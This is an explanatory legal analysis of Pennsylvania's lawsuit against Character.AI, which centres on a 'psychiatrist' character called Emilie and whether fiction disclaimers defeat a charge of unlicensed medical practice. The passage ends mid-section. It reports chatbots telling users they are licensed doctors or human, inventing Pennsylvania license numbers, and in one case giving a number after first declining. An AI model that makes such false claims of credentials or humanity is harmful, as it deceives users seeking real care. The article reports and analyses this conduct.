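# Character.AI's Fictional-Character Disclaimers as a Defense in Pennsylvania's Medical Impersonation Suit

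## What did Pennsylvania accuse Character.AI of?

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, Inc., the California company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, accusing it of practicing medicine without a license. The suit rests on a state investigator's conversation with "Emilie," a chatbot character that said it was licensed to practice psychiatry in Pennsylvania and gave a license number that the state calls invalid. The company declined to discuss the suit, but in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), it described its characters as user-created and fictional and pointed to disclaimers in every chat. The dispute is about whether a fictional character's statement that it holds a medical license still counts as a claim to be licensed when the chat carries a notice that the character is not a real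 person. No court has answered that question, and the state's account of Emilie remains an allegation. The company has since filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

### How Character.AI works

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people chat in writing with invented personalities called characters. A user creates a character by giving it a name, a description and instructions, and other users can then find it and chat with it. The basic service is free, and a subscription that costs $9.99 a month gives priority access and shorter waits. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, cites more than 20 million monthly active users worldwide and more than 18 million characters. The user figure comes from the company's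 own blog. The character figure comes from a website that compiles statistics, so it is less reliable.

Users write a character's description, but the company's large language model (LLM) writes its lines. An LLM is an AI system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge collection of books, articles, code and social media posts, adjusting it until its predictions fit the patterns in that collection. During a chat, the model bases its predictions on the character's description and the messages already exchanged. If the description includes "doctor of psychiatry" and the user asks about qualifications, the model is likely to answer as a psychiatrist would, with a medical school, some years of practice and perhaps a license. Prediction alone doesn't include checking whether these details are true.

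Chatbots generate license numbers the same way, both on Character.AI and on other services. About a month after the state sued, White (2026) tested competing services for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. Chatbots on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) produced false Pennsylvania medical license numbers on request. A ready-made Talkie character called "Dr. Jenna" gave the number 12345. A Replika character first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider, but supplied a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

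Kindroid's developers told White that a model set up as a physician produces a plausible license number "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation," and that it cannot query the medical board's registry. This explanation serves Kindroid's interests because it makes the number look like a by-product of role-play, but it does fit how language models work. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to have a medical license under the same circumstances, which suggests that the result depends on how a developer builds and instructs its product.

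### The state's investigation

A license is a state's permission to practice a profession, and practicing without one is unlawful. The Pennsylvania Department of State administers licenses through 29 boards, which range from medicine and nursing to barbering and are all listed in its *Disciplinary Actions January 2026* (2026). The department states on its complaint page, *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, that no AI chatbot holds a license for any health care profession in the state, so any chatbot's claim to hold one is false.

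The lawsuit grew out of a task force that Governor Josh Shapiro announced in February 2026. According to the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI*, the 12-member task force is part of the Department of State and evaluates whether AI companion bots are engaging in unlicensed practice under existing law. The department also set up a complaint form, a hotline and an email address for public reports. According to the same announcement, the department handles licensing, while the state's attorney general, Dave Sunday, has authority over consumer protection violations. That division probably explains why the later suit includes a licensing claim but no consumer deception claim.

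Less is known about why the task force picked Character.AI. White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, reported that all 12 task force members are department employees, that the department did not answer a request for their names, and that it had received 18 complaints since February. A spokesperson called the source of the complaint behind this case "confidential." Shapiro gave a somewhat different account on CNN, saying his administration had challenged the department to use the technology and see what risks it posed. Both accounts can be true, but it remains unclear whether any ordinary user complained about a Character.AI doctor.

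According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition, one of its Professional Conduct Investigators, working from Harrisburg, opened a free Character.AI account with his state email address. Shapiro stressed that the investigators "were not masking who they were," according to the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. The investigator then used the site's prompts to create a persona through which to talk to the site's characters. The state's lawyers do not describe that persona.

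He searched the site for "psychiatry," which returned many characters, and selected Emilie. Her description read: "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, 2026, the platform had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie. The petition does not define an interaction, so the figure could represent far fewer people.

The investigator described sadness, a sense of emptiness, constant tiredness and a lack of motivation. Emilie's reply brought up depression and invited him to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could carry out the assessment to see if medication might help, and Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." Emilie also said that she had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years, and was fully registered, with a specialty in psychiatry, with the General Medical Council, which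 registers doctors in the United Kingdom.

He then asked about Pennsylvania, his home state. Emilie replied, "I actually am licensed in PA," and mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia." Emilie's messages also included a Pennsylvania license number, PS306189. The department, which keeps the records, alleges that this is not a valid number for practicing medicine and surgery in the state.

Emilie's license number begins with "PS," the prefix of a psychologist's license rather than a psychiatrist's. The state's lawyers don't mention this mismatch. Psychiatrists are medical doctors and psychologists are not, and Pennsylvania licenses the two professions through separate boards. In a June 2025 list of disciplinary actions from the Pennsylvania Department of State (2025), a psychologist's license number begins with "PS." In the department's January 2026 list, a medical doctor's begins with "MD." Someone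 who knew the state's numbering could have spotted the mismatch, but few patients would, and the letters would make the number look more authentic to anyone else.

The petition documents Emilie's claim to a license far better than any medical advice, and its evidence is narrower than some descriptions of it. Shapiro said on CNN that the chatbot "was dispensing medical advice" within minutes and that the information was "really dangerous." *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026), a survey of state enforcement by three lawyers in private practice, describes several personas that offered assessments and treatment recommendations. The petition covers one conversation with one character. In the quoted or paraphrased parts, Emilie's messages raise the subject of depression and offer an assessment, but they contain no firm diagnosis and recommend no drug or other treatment.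 The state's lawyers reproduce only fragments of the chat, so a reader cannot tell what else the two sides wrote.

### The lawsuit

Pennsylvania, acting through the Department of State and its State Board of Medicine, filed *Commonwealth v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, No. 220 MD 2026, in the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, which hears suits brought by or against the state government. The only respondent is Character Technologies, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Redwood City, California. The state did not sue the user who set up Emilie, and its lawyers do not identify that person.

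The petition has a single count, violation of the Medical Practice Act. This Pennsylvania statute allows only licensed doctors to practice medicine or claim to be authorized to practice it. The state relies on two of the Act's provisions.

One is section 422.10 of Title 63, whose text appears in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 63 P.S. Professions and Occupations*. Unless the Act itself makes an exception, nobody other than a medical doctor may do any of the following:

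1. practice medicine and surgery;
2. "purport to practice" them;
3. use a title, such as medical doctor, physician, doctor of a particular disease, or an abbreviation of these, to "hold forth as authorized" to practice them;
4. "otherwise hold forth" as having that authorization.

Lawyers usually call the conduct in the last two items "holding out." The statute's list of titles doesn't include "psychiatrist," but the list is expressly open-ended.

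The other provision, section 422.38, makes it unlawful to practice medicine, or to "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a valid license. The medical board may ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, without having to show that the conduct injured any individual. If the court finds that the respondent has practiced unlawfully, it "shall enjoin him" from continuing until he obtains a license. An injunction does not rule out other civil or criminal penalties. The rule on injury is important here because the only person whose conversation the state describes is its own investigator, and nobody suggests that Emilie's messages harmed him.

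The Pennsylvania Department of State argues from these provisions that using the title "psychiatrist" and giving a false license number each count as holding oneself out as authorized to practice. The character does both and claims to hold a Pennsylvania medical license. Character Technologies has no license, so the department concludes that the company itself engaged in unauthorized practice through its AI system by letting the character present itself to the public this way. The department's lawyers do not explain why the character's words count as the company's own, and they never mention the disclaimers.

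In its petition, the state asks only that the court order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery." It does not seek money or specify what the company would have to change, whether by removing Emilie, removing every character with a medical title, or preventing the model from claiming to be licensed.

When Governor Shapiro's administration announced the case on May 5, it said that the state was "seeking a preliminary injunction," an order that would bind the company while the case was under way. The petition contains no such request. A state can make one in a separate application, but there is no public sign that Pennsylvania did. *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026), the Associated Press report on the filing, mentions only the request for an order to stop the unlawful practice. Taylor and colleagues refer in July to "injunctive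 relief" but don't mention a preliminary order or a hearing on one.

The notice attached to the petition gave the company 30 days from service to respond. According to Taylor and colleagues, the company then obtained a continuance that moved the deadline to September 1, 2026, four months after the state filed. This timetable also suggests that no request for emergency relief was pending, since one would normally have forced the company to respond much sooner.

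## What do the disclaimers say, and what exactly is the defense?

### The company's statement

Character Technologies responded publicly to the lawsuit in May 2026 with a short statement to journalists. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* gives the fullest version. A spokesperson declined to discuss the pending case but said that the site's characters are created by users and are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying." The spokesperson said the company places "prominent disclaimers in every chat" telling users that the character is not a real person and that what it says is fiction, along with further disclaimers against relying on characters for "any type of professional advice."

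In this version, "in every chat" applies only to the notice about fiction. The spokesperson did not say which chats carry the warning about professional advice. Shorter reports omit this distinction. Bloomberg Law combined the two points in one sentence, and Levy described a single set of disclaimers that covers both. The distinction matters because Emilie's chat may have carried only the notice about fiction.

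The spokesperson did not mention Emilie or medical licenses, and did not deny that the character gave a false license number. The statement doesn't seem tailored to this case. Engadget notes that the company pointed to similar disclaimers when Texas began investigating chatbots that pose as mental health professionals.

A company sued in Pennsylvania normally presents its formal defense in a court filing, either an answer to the allegations or preliminary objections, the state's term for early motions to dismiss. No such filing or ruling has come to light in No. 220 MD 2026. Character.AI's extended deadline to respond was September 1, 2026, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court that describes Pennsylvania's action. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) covers the notice in detail and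 reports no answer or ruling in the case. The company may have filed a response that no journalist or law firm has written about, but for now the public knows its defense only from press statements.

Lawyers have already started to add to this defense. The law firm Dechert attributes to Character.AI the argument that a user who has been told a chat is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Dechert cites no filing for this argument, which does not appear in the company's statement to Engadget. A commentator quoted by TechTarget predicted that the company would invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. That is plausible, but the company has not publicly made the argument in this case.

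### What users see on the screen

Character.AI's original disclaimer was one line at the start of each chat: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Techopedia reported it in a discussion of the site's celebrity chatbots, along with some people's argument that the line marked those chatbots as parody. The line did not mention AI, licenses or professional advice.

Character.AI rewrote the disclaimer in late 2024, after a Florida mother sued in October over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a relationship with one of the site's characters. The company first promised a "revised disclaimer," as quoted by Futurism, in an update that also included plans for a separate model for users under 18. A second suit, filed in Texas in December, also objected to characters styled as therapists and psychologists. Harrison Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges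 FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots* that the Texas plaintiffs argued these characters broke laws against acting as a mental health professional without a license. The American Psychological Association raised the same concern that month in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

The company announced the new disclaimers and other safety changes for teenagers on December 12, 2024, according to *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits*. It had therefore faced a complaint about unlicensed chatbot therapists more than 16 months before Pennsylvania sued.

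That history could hurt the company. Cooley (2026), a law firm's note on the case, warns that disclaimers can serve as evidence that a company knew the law. However, the provisions Pennsylvania relies on do not mention knowledge or intent, so this may matter little to the request for an injunction.

When the company announced the changes, a reporter for The Verge visited the site and found that every character now had a small note (*Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*). The note began, "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person," and told users to "treat everything it says as fiction" and not to rely on it "as fact or advice."

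A character called "Therapist" had an additional notice, in a yellow box with a warning symbol. It read, "this is not a real person or licensed professional," and added that nothing in the chat was a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. The character's tagline was "I'm a licensed CBT therapist," referring to cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talk therapy. The company left this false claim on the page alongside a notice contradicting it.

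In STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Ellen Hengesbach of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund described a two-hour conversation with a "Therapist" character. The additional notice about licensed professionals was at the top of the page before the conversation began, but it disappeared once Hengesbach started sending messages. A reminder at the bottom remained throughout. It read, "This is A.I. and not a real person," and repeated the instruction to treat everything as fiction.

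As Hengesbach quotes it, this reminder is shorter than the note in The Verge and lacks the sentence about fact or advice. Hengesbach may have left that sentence out, or the company may have cut it. If the quotation is complete, then for almost the whole conversation the user could see on screen that the therapist was fictional but not that it was unlicensed. A careful reader could infer that it was unlicensed, but the company had written a sentence that addressed licenses directly, and that sentence was gone by the time the character could make any claims in the chat.

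This was one user's experience with one character, and the layout may vary. According to RoboRhythms' *Why C.AI Puts Warnings on Some Chatbots*, a hobbyist's blog post, the warning sometimes appears at the start of a conversation, sometimes near the text box, and sometimes only when users scroll back.

The characters' messages can also contradict the notices. When Harrison Dupré asked a popular "therapist" character whether it was a real person, it replied, "Haha yes a human." It also claimed to be licensed and to have a Harvard degree. The company's language model generates the character's replies, while the disclaimer at the foot of the chat is fixed text.

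### Did Emilie's chat carry the additional notice?

Whether the investigator saw the additional disclaimer depends on how the company decides which characters get it, and published accounts differ. Harrison Dupré quotes a spokesperson saying that it goes on characters with "psychologist," "therapist," "doctor" or similar terms "in their names." Emilie's name contains no such term. If the company applied that rule literally, the investigator would have seen only the general notice about fiction.

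The Verge, however, reported that the notice would appear on bots that "include descriptions like" therapist or doctor, and TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also refers to how a character is described. Emilie's description began "Doctor of psychiatry," so the notice should have appeared if the filter checked descriptions. The spokesperson's wording is more direct evidence than a reporter's paraphrase, but the spokesperson could have used "names" loosely to describe a broader filter.

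Users' reports suggest a broader filter. According to RoboRhythms, people have seen the warning on characters based on Doctor Strange, a comic-book sorcerer; Thanos, a comic-book villain; and Mr. Darcy from *Pride and Prejudice*. A search for the word "doctor" in names would catch only the first. These are secondhand reports on a hobbyist's site, so they are weak evidence.

The spokesperson's remark and the two news reports also date from around the time of the 2024 changes, and the company may have revised its rule since. The state's lawyers do not describe the investigator's screen, and the company has not said what appeared on it. A screenshot of the session would show whether the notice was there. If it was, the company can say that the notice explicitly contradicted Emilie's claim to a license. Otherwise, the company has to rely on the general instruction to treat everything as fiction.

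### The terms of service

Character.AI's terms of service also contain warnings. Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the terms, found that the version in force on July 8, 2026 dated from August 27, 2025, so the same terms probably applied when the investigator used the site. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes a clause under which users "bear all risks associated with" using generated content and are told not to rely on its "accuracy or completeness." The terms also cap the company's liability at $100.

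Clauses like these mainly protect a company against customers who sue for damages. Pennsylvania is not suing as a customer and has not asked for money, so a liability cap and an agreement about who bears the risk probably do little for the company here. The clauses also do little to inform users, who are much less likely to read the terms of service than a notice in the chat.

The community guidelines are more relevant. ConductAtlas reproduces a passage that tells users not to "seek to receive or provide medical, legal, financial, or tax advice" on the platform. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) point out in *No license required*, a report by two consumer groups, that the company's rules forbid creators from making chatbots that give medical advice. They easily found such characters anyway, and they call on the company to enforce its policies.

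The company could reply that its rules forbid medical advice, not medical characters. A doctor in a hospital drama, for example, gives no medical advice to the user playing along. This distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain when a user describes real symptoms, as the investigator appeared to do. The additional notice also shows that the company expected characters with professional titles to remain on the site. It labeled at least some of them, though it could have removed them or blocked claims that they were licensed.

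### Three claims in one defense

The company's statement combines three claims, which together make up its fiction defense:

1. A user made the character.
2. The character is fictional.
3. The company told users that it is fictional.

A court could accept any one of these and reject the others, because each answers a different objection.

The claim that a user made Emilie is an argument about who is responsible. The Pennsylvania Department of State accepts in its petition that users create the site's characters, so the dispute is likely to be over what Emilie's creator contributed. The public description calls Emilie a doctor of psychiatry but does not mention Pennsylvania, a license or a license number. According to Techopedia, creators can also use a "Definition" field to write sample dialogs that teach the character how to respond. Nobody has published Emilie's definition. If the creator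 wrote the claim to a license there, the company has a stronger case for blaming the user. Otherwise, the company's model generated the claim during the chat.

Whether Emilie is fictional does not depend on who created the character. Fiction also does not always need a label. When an actor plays a surgeon on stage, the audience understands without a notice that the actor is not claiming a medical license. The second sentence of Emilie's description, "You are her patient," supports the company because it gives the user a part to play. But a role is harder to distinguish from a factual claim in this exchange than in a theater, because the investigator asked about licensing in the state where he actually lived, and the character answered with a number in the format of a real Pennsylvania license.

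The disclaimers support only the claim that the company told users its characters were fictional. That claim depends on what the notice said, where it appeared and how long it stayed on screen. The company could win on this point even if a court doubted that Emilie was fiction in any ordinary sense, because a clear notice might correct a false statement wherever the statement came from. If it lost on this point, it could still argue that a user was responsible.

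According to Dechert, the company also argues that users cannot reasonably rely on what they know to be fiction. Reliance matters when people sue because they believed a false statement and were harmed as a result. Pennsylvania does not allege that anyone relied on Emilie, and the medical board does not have to prove an injury, so this argument would address a claim the state has not made.

Dechert reports that the New York Senate passed a bill on May 26, 2026 under which chatbot operators could not "waive or disclaim liability" by telling consumers that they are talking to a chatbot. The bill was then awaiting action in the state Assembly. The provisions of Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act cited in the state's suit contain no comparable rule, so Pennsylvania's courts would have to decide what effect a disclaimer has.

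The state's lawyers have not directly addressed that question, because their petition never mentions the disclaimers, but their theory of the case implicitly challenges them. The Pennsylvania Department of State treats the title and the false license number as violations in themselves. On this theory, the violation is complete once the character makes the claim, even if a notice appears elsewhere on the screen, and the state does not have to prove what any user believed. The state has not answered the obvious objection that the disclaimer is part of the context in which users read Emilie's words and so helps determine what they mean.

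## Does calling a character fictional stop its license claim from breaking the Medical Practice Act?

Calling a character fictional probably does not stop its license claim from breaking the Act, at least when a user sincerely asks whether the character holds a license. The provisions Pennsylvania cites contain no exception for fiction, and the state does not have to prove that anyone believed Emilie. Character.AI therefore has to argue that a statement made inside a labeled fiction is not a claim to be authorized to practice medicine. This argument is serious, and no Pennsylvania appellate decision appears to have settled it.

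### What each prohibition requires

The ban on unlicensed medical practice concerns what a person does. The Act defines medicine and surgery by their objectives, "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man," and defines the healing arts as "the science and skill of diagnosis and treatment in any manner whatsoever." *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (Friedman, 2008), a Commonwealth Court opinion about an unlicensed midwife, quotes both definitions. Neither definition depends on what the patient believes, so a plumber who diagnoses and treats a neighbor's pneumonia is practicing medicine even if the neighbor knows he is a plumber.

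A fiction label therefore does little to defend against this charge if the care is real. But the petition quotes no diagnosis or treatment, which is a problem for the state. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, an essay by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and I. Glenn Cohen, explains why it is especially hard in mental health to separate emotional support from diagnosis or therapy. Therapists treat people largely by talking to them, so the same exchange can be any of the three.

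To "purport" to practice medicine is to profess or appear to practice it, often falsely. The ban covers a fraud who only seems to treat people, so the company can't answer the charge by saying the character wasn't practicing real medicine. But "purport" fits someone who pretends in order to be believed much better than it fits people who pretend together, as children do when they play hospital. The state's lawyers also use the word loosely when they write that the character "purports to hold a license," since the Act bans purporting to practice. A false claim to a license fits more naturally under the bans on holding forth.

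The Medical Practice Act bars people from using a title to appear "authorized" to practice. Pennsylvania's 1911 medical statute treated the title separately. Orlady (1921), in *Commonwealth v. Read*, describes an indictment under that law that listed "assuming the title of doctor of medicine and surgery" in addition to holding oneself forth as a practitioner. The current Act joins the two, so Character.AI can argue that using a title breaks the ban only if it is used to claim legal permission to practice. The state's law on osteopathic doctors, reproduced by FindLaw, instead covers a person who holds himself out "as able" to do the work, which concerns skill rather than legal permission.

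That distinction might help a character that is only called "Doctor." It does not help Emilie much, because "I actually am licensed in PA" directly claims legal permission. Even if a court ignores the title, that sentence and the false license number fit the remaining ban, on "otherwise" holding oneself forth as authorized.

None of the four bans requires the state to prove deception, reliance or harm. Likewise, according to the Petrie-Flom Center essay, the prohibited representation can itself trigger enforcement. Security Boulevard's *Is My Robot Licensed to Practice Medicine?* (2026), however, describes a theory of "representation and reliance," in which the chatbot induced users to depend on its claim. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* describes chatbots as deceiving users. Both descriptions would better suit a fraud or consumer protection case.

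Still, a person who holds forth has to convey something to someone, so rehearsing a doctor's part in an empty room would not count. The company can also ask for a narrow reading, because violations of the Act can lead to criminal punishment and Pennsylvania courts construe penal provisions strictly. It can therefore argue that Emilie's words, read in context, conveyed no claim to a license.

### The argument from fiction

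The company's press statement supports an argument with three premises:

1. The company labels everything a character writes as fiction.
2. A statement offered as fiction asserts nothing about the real world.
3. Holding forth as authorized to practice medicine requires an assertion.

If all three are true, Emilie no more claimed a license than an actor does when reading a line in a play. This defense differs from the reliance argument that Dechert attributes to the company because its premise is that Emilie made no claim at all.

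The state can argue that the label covers too much. Character.AI's notice told users to treat everything as fiction, but much of what Emilie wrote was about real things. Imperial College London has a medical school, the General Medical Council registers doctors, and the feelings the investigator described are common symptoms of depression. A blanket notice does not help a user separate the true parts from the invented ones. Emilie also contradicted the notice when the user asked about it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) suggests that regulators may look past "boilerplate warnings" to what users experience, particularly when the AI system claims a license.

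The company could reply that "everything" is a simple rule and plainly includes license numbers. That is a fair reading of the words, but it is less convincing as an account of how people use the site, because a user who followed the rule strictly would also have to disregard a character's advice to call an ambulance.

People can make real claims inside invented stories, even though fiction usually asserts nothing because its audience knows the conventions. When a detergent commercial features a made-up family, the manufacturer is still claiming that the detergent removes stains. The state's best fact is that the investigator asked about a Pennsylvania license. The true answer can be found in a public register, and a patient would have a practical reason to ask.

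The law firm Alston & Bird's advisory *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) says the company's defense "may struggle" because Emilie's claims about credentials and licensure were so specific. Specificity alone proves little, since fictional characters can have specific details too, such as Sherlock Holmes's street address. A specific detail matters more when it answers a question and someone might act on the answer.

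The state could also deny that holding oneself forth requires an assertion. An unlicensed person might do it silently, by hanging diplomas in an office with an examination table. A profile that appears in a search for "psychiatry" and offers to book an assessment does something similar. This is the state's weakest answer, because the diplomas also convey a message, and the same objects can appear on a film set without conveying it.

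The company has a good reply to the point about the investigator's question, which is that he was playing a part too. He was using a persona, and Emilie's description cast him as her patient. On this account, one invented person asked another about her license, and Emilie stayed in role. The Pennsylvania Department of State does not say whether the persona also lived in Pennsylvania or whether the symptoms were the investigator's own. An obviously invented life story for the persona would make the exchange look like a game, but the reply is weak if the persona was little more than a username.

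The state can answer that undercover investigators always pretend. An unlicensed dentist cannot defend himself by pointing out that the investigator's toothache was fake. The comparison is imperfect because the dentist thinks he is treating a real patient, while Character.AI offers personas to all its users as part of the entertainment.

An injunction concerns what the service's characters say to future users. The language model receives only the text of the chat, and a worried user may type exactly what a playful one would. A journalist got a similar result four days after the state sued. According to Smith (2026), in *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania's Character.AI lawsuit a 'practical' first step*, a user-created "Medical professional" character described itself as a "trained, licensed mental health professional" when asked whether it was really licensed.

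### Testing both readings

Read literally, the state's petition makes using a doctor's title or a false license number a violation in itself, while the company's defense makes the fictional label protect everything a character says. Both readings give bad results in some cases.

If a television actor's character recited a Pennsylvania license number, no sensible court would enjoin the broadcast, so the state has to concede that the words alone are not enough to violate the Act. It would presumably say that the actor is not holding *himself* out as a doctor. But that argument relies on context, so the state cannot ignore the disclaimers, which are also part of the context.

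Suppose the same actor sits in a shopping mall in a white coat. A stranger describes chest pains, and the actor tells him it is a pulled muscle. The actor is at least purporting to practice medicine. Under the company's reading, he would not be violating the Act if he also wore a small badge that said "entertainer," but few judges would accept that. Unlike a television viewer, the stranger has brought a real problem and received an answer to it.

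The company's best case is role-play between two people who both know it is a game. If one friend plays a psychiatrist and the other invents an illness, neither holds forth as a licensed doctor. A rule that banned their game because one of them made up a license number would be hard to justify. Many conversations on Character.AI may be like this. Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Newsday that the site may raise different ethical questions from ChatGPT because it explicitly markets itself as a place for fictional role-play.

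The difficulty comes when the user stops role-playing. Suppose that after an hour, the user types, "Seriously, are you a real doctor? I'm thinking of stopping my medication." A decent human partner would drop the role. One who replied, "Yes, I'm licensed in Pennsylvania," would be holding forth as a licensed doctor, even if the conversation began as role-play. Under the company's reading, the same reply from a character is still protected because the notice on the screen has not changed. The state's reading gives the right answer here.

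Emilie's exchange falls somewhere between the friends' game and the earnest question. A court could handle all four cases by asking whether a reasonable person in the user's position could take the claim as a real answer to a real question. The label would be evidence of how such a person would understand the chat, but it would not automatically decide the case. A clear notice about licenses would count for more than a general one about fiction. This approach resembles the net impression test in consumer protection law, but the Act does not state such a test, so a Pennsylvania court would have to adopt it.

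### Pennsylvania decisions on unlicensed practice

The most useful Pennsylvania precedent concerns Diane Goslin, a lay midwife with no nursing degree who attended births for Amish and other families. In 2007 the State Board of Medicine ordered her to stop and fined her $10,000 for practicing medicine and $1,000 for practicing midwifery without a license. Her business cards identified her as a Certified Professional Midwife, a credential from a private registry. Both sides agreed that she told people she was not a state-licensed nurse-midwife.

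The board concluded that Goslin had practiced medicine but had not held herself out as authorized to do so. In 2008, the Commonwealth Court reversed both her fines, one for practicing medicine and one for midwifery. Judge Friedman reasoned that midwifery cannot be the same as medicine under the Act, because the Act allows licensed nurse-midwives, who are not doctors, to practice midwifery. The court reversed the midwifery fine because the board had charged Goslin under one statute and found that she had violated another.

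The board's findings show that a person can practice without holding out, or the reverse. Being candid about a missing license bears on holding out, but it does not make unlicensed treatment lawful. In *Goslin v. State Board of Medicine*, Smith-Ribner dissented on the medicine charge, arguing that it is "not up to the pregnant woman" to decide that untrained people may practice medicine. The dissent is not binding, and it concerned physical care such as Pap tests. But if a court followed its reasoning, a user's knowledge that a character is fictional would not excuse real treatment given in the chat.

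Friedman also criticized the board for "inexplicably" leaving Goslin's disclosure out of its findings. That helps Character.AI a little, because it suggests that what a person tells clients about her license is relevant. But the court did not have to decide whether a disclaimer defeats a charge of holding oneself out as a doctor, since the board had already cleared Goslin of that charge. Her disclosure was also much stronger than Character.AI's, because she gave it herself, it addressed her license, and nothing in the opinion suggests that she ever contradicted it. Emilie's notice, if it was only the general one, did not mention licenses, and Emilie claimed to have one.

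The company could base a more technical argument on a footnote in the opinion. Friedman observed that the Act's penalty provisions did not permit a fine for holding oneself out as a nurse-midwife, although section 422.38 makes it unlawful to "attempt to offer to practice" as one without a license. Pennsylvania is suing under that section, which allows injunctions against unlawful practice and does not mention holding forth. The company could argue that the section does not allow an injunction against a false claim to a license made without any practice or offer to practice.

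The state has two good replies. The first is that Section 422.10, which lists all four bans, is headed "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery," so the legislature apparently regarded holding forth as a form of unauthorized practice. The second is that Emilie's offer of an assessment looks like an offer to practice, and the state would be wise to rely on it more than its petition does.

Pennsylvania's courts hold licensing boards to the exact charge they bring. Marshall Dennehey's *Evans v. Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs* describes how, in 2011, the Commonwealth Court threw out a penalty against a man who had practiced geology after his license lapsed, because the board had charged him under the wrong rule. He had also argued that he never held himself out to his client as a licensed Pennsylvania geologist. Boards can win when they bring the right charge. In 2022,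 the same court upheld a finding that Maria McElwee had practiced veterinary medicine without a license, according to *"Scope of Practice" Alert*, a notice from the state's veterinary association, PVMA. Neither decision involved someone who claimed to be playing a character.

### What happened to Quicken Family Lawyer

In a closer comparison, a court had to decide whether legal software with a disclaimer could break a licensing law. Quicken Family Lawyer, sold in the 1990s, asked users questions and used their answers to produce wills, leases and other documents. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology*, that selling it was unauthorized practice of law. The judge found that the program did more than supply blank forms, because it adapted documents to each user and gave an impression of reliability.

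The judge found the program's disclaimer inadequate. It appeared automatically only the first time someone ran the program after installing it, so a second member of the household might never see it. Character.AI's general notice is better because it stays on the screen. The additional notice about licensed professionals is closer to the disclaimer the judge rejected, at least in the chat where it disappeared once the user began typing.

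Within months, the Texas legislature excluded software and similar products from the definition of practicing law if they state "clearly and conspicuously" that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The federal appeals court then vacated the ruling against Quicken, so that ruling has no force as precedent, even in Texas. The new statute saved the product by giving its disclaimer legal effect, and Pennsylvania's legislature has not passed one like it for medical chatbots.

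The comparison is limited because Quicken Family Lawyer was never presented as an attorney. The Texas case was about doing a lawyer's work, and the exemption covers products clearly labeled as no substitute for a lawyer. It would be odd to extend that reasoning to a character that claims to hold a medical license.

California's medical licensing law has a similar arrangement, a safe harbor for unlicensed health practitioners. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI, argues that the company cannot use the safe harbor, partly because it did not disclose that its model was unlicensed. The complaint also cites limits on the safe harbor, such as a bar on willfully diagnosing and treating someone in a way that risks serious harm. In both states, legislators attached conditions to the protection a disclaimer provides.

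Some newer laws explicitly restrict AI's use of professional titles. Delaware now prohibits a "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse," according to Cooley. Oregon has a similar ban for nursing titles, according to the National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The company could argue that these laws would be unnecessary if older licensing statutes already covered chatbots. Brown argues in *No AI Law, No Problem*, written for the law firm Duane Morris, that licensing laws are usually technology-neutral, so the lack of an AI statute leaves no gap. Brown's argument is stronger, since legislatures often pass specific laws to remove doubt. Still, there is real doubt about whether Pennsylvania's Act covers chatbots, because it was written for people, who know whether their claims are serious.

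The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes a newer lawsuit over legal work done by software. The insurer Nippon Life blames ChatGPT for helping a woman named Dela Torre challenge a settlement she had already signed. According to the complaint, she filed 21 motions with the chatbot's help. As with Quicken, the accusation is about the work the software did, and no character claimed to be a lawyer.

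### The suits against ChatGPT

Several 2026 lawsuits accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license through ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT normally answers as an AI assistant rather than as an invented doctor, these suits are examples of licensing claims in which the defendant can't call the conversation fiction.

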